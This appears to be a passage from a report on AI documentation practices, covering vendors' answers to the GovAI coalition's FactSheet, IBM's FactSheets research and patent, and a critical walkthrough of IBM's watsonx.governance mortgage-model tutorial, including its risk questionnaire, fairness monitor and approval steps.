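Several vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a way to present their product. The coalition's registry is searchable, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. But competitors can read it too, and vendors expected that anything they wrote to a government might become public under freedom of information laws. One said its methods were the last thing it would put on the form, because they gave it an advantage over others. Developers at IBM had a similar worry in 2019, although they were writing for imagined readers.

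Some vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to. Many build their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and do not know what data that company used. The coalition asked how the vendor trained the system, a question that suits a company that trained its own model, as IBM's developers had.

The officials did not all want the same information. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how a system solves the problem, not how it works. An AI programme manager in a larger city was always thinking about training data, because of the risks of AI for women and people of colour. Under IBM's method, these two readers would probably have separate templates, but here they get the same answers.

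The study cannot separate the effect of a fixed template from the effect of having a seller fill it in, because none of the forms was tailored to one agency. The answers on performance suggest that the seller's incentives matter more. The coalition asks vendors directly for their current performance, but more than half gave no result, and rewording the question for a particular reader would hardly have changed that. The fixed template more clearly caused the gaps about training data, and some vendors proposed a standard option for vendors that use a common model.

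The coalition's sample answers may not have helped. The parts from IBM are informative, with three accuracy figures and an admission that nobody had evaluated a possible bias. The added parts contain much less detail. When asked for the methodology and results of any independent study, the fictitious vendor replies that results are available on request. The vendor also mentions the system's effect on "transit performance", although the system classifies sounds. The later version of the form has no sample answers.

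### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the form to begin a conversation rather than rely on it to assess quality. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone, and want agencies to combine it with independent audits, trials and tests. A city privacy specialist described one such conversation, in which a vendor gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted that the agency was not trying to catch it out. The two then improved the system together. This exchange resembles the reader's review in step six of IBM's method.

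The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is a handful of interviews. The researchers did not track purchases to see how often follow-up questions produced the missing test results. Conversations also take staff time and technical knowledge, which small local governments often lack, and an agency that wants to compare ten vendors in the registry still needs written answers. The sample probably makes vendors look better than they are on average, since all of them had already chosen to work with the coalition. But the researchers scored what vendors were willing to publish, and vendors may disclose more in private.

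An agency has some leverage before it signs. The coalition's model contract requires a vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date, but a vague answer would apparently satisfy that clause. The agency could also make the purchase conditional on a performance figure and a description of the test that produced it.

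## Which facts can software collect during a model's life?

The vendors who filled in the GovAI FactSheet described systems already on sale. In 2019, Hind and colleagues had recommended collecting facts earlier, while people are still building and testing the model. They observed that people never notice most potentially interesting facts and quickly forget others. The few they record end up in unconnected systems and are hard to assemble into one document.

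### An open interface and a shared repository

Hind and colleagues proposed an open API (application programming interface), a published set of commands that any tool could use to register a model, post facts about it to a shared FactSheet repository and retrieve them later. A training tool could post an accuracy score, for example, and its developers would not need to know which monitoring program or report would later use the score.

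The alternative was a single integrated system containing every tool in the AI lifecycle. Hind and colleagues thought this was possible but would probably put unacceptable limits on an organisation's choice of tools and way of working. A business owner may set a performance target in business modelling software, while a data scientist measures bias in a notebook and a compliance officer works in a risk management system. An open interface lets all three keep their tools, but someone has to connect each tool before it can contribute facts.

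Policies in the repository would specify which facts to collect during development. Templates would select and arrange the facts for each type of reader. A regulator, for instance, may need to confirm that certain tests took place without seeing the model's internal structure. Access tags on the facts would hide proprietary details from readers without permission. Because the policies are separate from the templates, an organisation can collect a fact before it knows who will need it.

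IBM applied for a patent on a similar design in November 2019. In *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022), a template can also set limits, such as production accuracy above 85%, and trigger an event when a model breaches one. The software adds new results to a FactSheet without replacing old ones and starts a new version whenever the model changes, so the organisation can compare a model's performance in use with its performance during development. If an application contains several models, the software combines their FactSheets and adds facts about the application itself.

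### Facts that a person has to write

Software can record anything that leaves a trace in a tool, such as the version of the training data, the training settings and the accuracy on a test set. It can also record drift, which is a change in the data or in the model's performance after deployment. Recording these facts automatically works well against forgetting, which had led to several hours of searching for the history of one small dataset.

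The patent includes both kinds of fact in an example about a loan model. Software can supply the number of data points in the training set (70,615), the mean annual income in it ($72,196) and, once the model is running, the share of loans accepted (73.2%) and the average profit ($278). The business owner specifies that the model is highly critical and that its purpose, which a reader could not infer from these figures, is to help loan managers judge creditworthiness.

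Hind and colleagues cited a European Union checklist as an extreme example of what software cannot capture. It asks whether an AI system could interfere with its users' decisions in unintended ways, and whether its developers have considered foreseeable misuse. Only people who know the system and its setting can answer such questions.

Software can check for bias, for example by comparing approval rates for two groups, but someone first has to choose the groups and the measure. In the example of the city's repair service, software using standard metrics would not have compared crowded streets with empty ones unless someone had thought of that problem.

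Hind and colleagues suggested several aids for facts that people have to write. If user testing shows that a question is hard to understand, rewording it may help. If people understand the question but answer it badly, hints or examples of good answers may help. When developers keep marking a question "not applicable", as they did with bias, a wizard could lead them through steps to a suitable answer. The evidence for such aids is weak so far. Neither examples nor preparatory questions clearly helped in the later 20-minute writing test, which did not include a wizard.

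### From research to watsonx.governance

Dobrin (2020) announced on 9 December that IBM planned to add automated FactSheets to Watson Studio, its software for data scientists, during 2021. In the announced version, the FactSheet template now also determined which facts to collect, which combined two parts of the research design. By March 2021 the software was generating PDFs, which BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* (2021) described as meant for knowledgeable staff, such as data scientists and regulators.

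The product, AI Factsheets, has changed its place in IBM's range several times:

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Cloud release as part of Watson Knowledge Catalog, IBM's data catalogue |
| Version 4.7 | Becomes a separate service |
| Version 4.8 | Available separately or within watsonx.governance |
| Version 5.3 (December 2025) | Supported only within watsonx.governance |
| Version 5.4 (June 2026) | Same restriction |

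Sabhlok (2022) announced the cloud release in *Introducing AI Factsheets on Cloud Pak for Data as a Service*, and IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data* covers the separation. IBM's product page for version 5.4, *AI Factsheets*, includes the current restriction but still describes the separate service as an option. Organisations that run AI Factsheets alone have to migrate.

The larger product, watsonx.governance, combines AI Factsheets with Watson OpenScale, which evaluates and monitors models, and OpenPages, which manages risk assessments and approvals. According to IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case*, an organisation can track machine learning models, Python functions, prompt templates (reusable instructions for a generative model) and models built with other companies' tools. For a prompt template, IBM records the name and provider of the underlying model, the prompt and its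 variables, the settings and the latest evaluation. This record identifies the model but does not cover how its provider trained it, which many of the GovAI vendors did not know either.

IBM added prompts for chat in December 2025, but according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, an organisation can evaluate them only after putting them into a production space. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a prompt for production therefore has to get test results another way. That month IBM also introduced monitoring for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that run on its watsonx Orchestrate platform. The software collects a trace of what each agent does and calculates metrics from it. Before adopting an agent, an organisation can also use a risk questionnaire about the agent's training, inputs and behaviour.

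### A mortgage model at Golden Bank

Lifecycle governance means an organisation follows a model from the first request into production and records who checks and approves it. IBM demonstrates this with an invented company, Golden Bank, which wants to offer low-rate mortgage renewals to people who apply online. In IBM's *AI governance use case*, business analysts request a mortgage approval model, data scientists build it, and engineers deploy and evaluate it. IBM's two-part *AI governance tutorial* explains the process in detail.

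| Stage | Main facts | Who or what supplies them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Purpose, description, owner | A person, in a form | Tells data scientists what to build |
| Notebook and training | Training metrics and tags | Code in the notebook | Informs the risk assessment |
| Test deployment | Deployment details, lifecycle phase | The platform | Shows the validator which deployment to test |
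| Risk assessment | Accuracy, type of use, protected groups, risk tier | A person answers questions; software calculates the tier | Helps the model owner decide whether to send the model for validation |
| Evaluation | Quality, fairness, reasons for decisions | Watson OpenScale | Gives the validator evidence for the review |
| Review and approval | Conclusion, comments, status | The validator, reviewer and approver | Lets the approver decide on production |
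| Report | Facts from the earlier stages | AI Factsheets | Gives colleagues a copy to read or archive |

The process starts with a form. The model's stated purpose is to help automate mortgage decisions and "decide if the person should be given a mortgage or not". This leaves open whether a loan officer can overrule the model, which an applicant or a regulator would probably want to know.

The data scientist then runs a notebook that sets up AI Factsheets, loads the training data, builds the model and saves it. This takes one to three minutes, and the code records the training metrics as it runs. The data scientist still has to choose to track the model in the bank's inventory. According to IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*, the software collects facts about models and prompts "you explicitly track", so an untracked model could be missing from the inventory.

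After deploying the model to a test space, the user answers a risk questionnaire. The training accuracy is already in the system, but the user has to copy and paste it from one screen to another, which can introduce errors. The software then calculates a risk tier from 1 (high) to 3 (low), which the user can override.

One of the questions is whether the training data contain information on protected groups. The tutorial tells the user to answer "No" because the data are anonymised. But in the second part, the user checks whether the model treats women and men equally, and can view the results for the training data alone. The data therefore appear to include gender, which anonymisation does not necessarily remove. A wrong answer could lower the calculated risk, and the tutorial has no step for correcting it. In 2019, Hind and colleagues had worried about answers like this.

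### Evaluation and approval

For the evaluation, a second notebook sets up the monitors, and the user uploads data held out of training. Watson OpenScale measures quality as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen applicant who should get a mortgage above one who shouldn't. Guessing would score 0.5, the bank requires 0.7, and the model scores at least 0.9.

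The fairness monitor divides the approval rate for women by the rate for men. The bank requires at least 80%, so if the model approves half of the men, it must approve at least 40% of the women. Watson OpenScale also switches the gender in applicants' data, along with related inputs, to see how the model's decisions change. The model scores over 100%, so it approves women at a higher rate than men. IBM concludes that the model is "treating all applicants fairly", but the monitor covers only gender, not race or age, and a minimum score for women cannot detect unfairness to men.

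For individual decisions, the software also shows the user which inputs most influenced the result. For example, a poor credit history and high debt may have outweighed a sufficient income. This helps the bank explain a refusal to an applicant and lets the model's owner check that the reasons make sense.

The validator then reviews the model and records whether it passed. A reviewer confirms that validation is complete, and an approver looks at the risk assessment and the review before allowing the model into production. In the tutorial, one user plays all these roles and enters "Passed Review" straight after starting the validation, which is understandable in a demonstration. But uploading the validator's report is optional, so the system can contain a complete series of approvals with very little evidence of what the validator tested.

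Finally, the user exports a report as a PDF, web page or Word document. The basic version contains an overview of the model, and the full version adds details of the models and deployments.

### How much of the research design survived

IBM kept part of the open interface. It distributes the Python software that collects facts under the MIT licence, so others can reuse the code. The software works in notebooks outside IBM's cloud and with other companies' machine learning platforms. In 2022, Sabhlok named Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning as sources. Data scientists can therefore keep their own tools, as Hind and colleagues wanted. But the facts go into IBM's inventory, and since version 5.3 an organisation can no longer run AI Factsheets without the rest of watsonx.governance.

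Support for agents built elsewhere is less complete. An organisation can list them in a catalogue, according to IBM's *Using governed agentic catalog*, but in May 2026 a user of the IBM Ideas Portal asked IBM to extend its operational support to these agents (*AgentOps for External Agents using OpenTelemetry in IBM watsonx Governance*, 2026).

IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet* explains how an organisation can define its own facts for a model or use case and choose the order in which they appear. A custom fact could have recorded known risks for the regulatory specialist in the healthcare study, if someone had asked what she needed.

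An organisation can give different readers different views, but it has to design them itself. The two standard reports differ in how much they contain, and neither is written for a particular role. IBM's *Managing and customizing report templates* describes how to download a standard template and change it. Attached files appear in a report only as links, and users must download them from the software itself. An outside regulator who receives the PDF may therefore be unable to open the validator's report.

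The product differs most from the patent in how it handles past results. A FactSheet in the product keeps only the latest activity in each category, so an evaluation in production overwrites the one from before production. If a model scored 0.9 in testing and 0.75 in use, its current FactSheet would show only 0.75, and a reader could not see the decline unless someone had exported a report earlier. The design in the patent would have kept both results so that people could compare them.

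### What a complete record can leave out

IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* describes factsheets as a repository of "all relevant model information". IBM also credits watsonx.governance with a 150% increase in operational efficiency at Infosys, an IT services company with more than 2,700 AI use cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without a definition of efficiency and a comparison. In a survey that IBM commissioned in 2020, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation. This suggests demand for automation but doesn't show how much time the software saves. There is no known independent evaluation of the product.

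IBM calls the FactSheet "a complete record of the current state of the asset". It can be complete in the sense that every field has an up-to-date value, but whoever chose the fields may not have anticipated what a particular reader needs. In the tutorial, Golden Bank is opening its mortgage renewals to online applicants, who may differ from its earlier customers in age, income or credit history. A validator would want to know whether the training data represent these applicants, but no step in the tutorial covers this. A drift monitor might reveal the difference, but only after the model had made decisions about real applicants.
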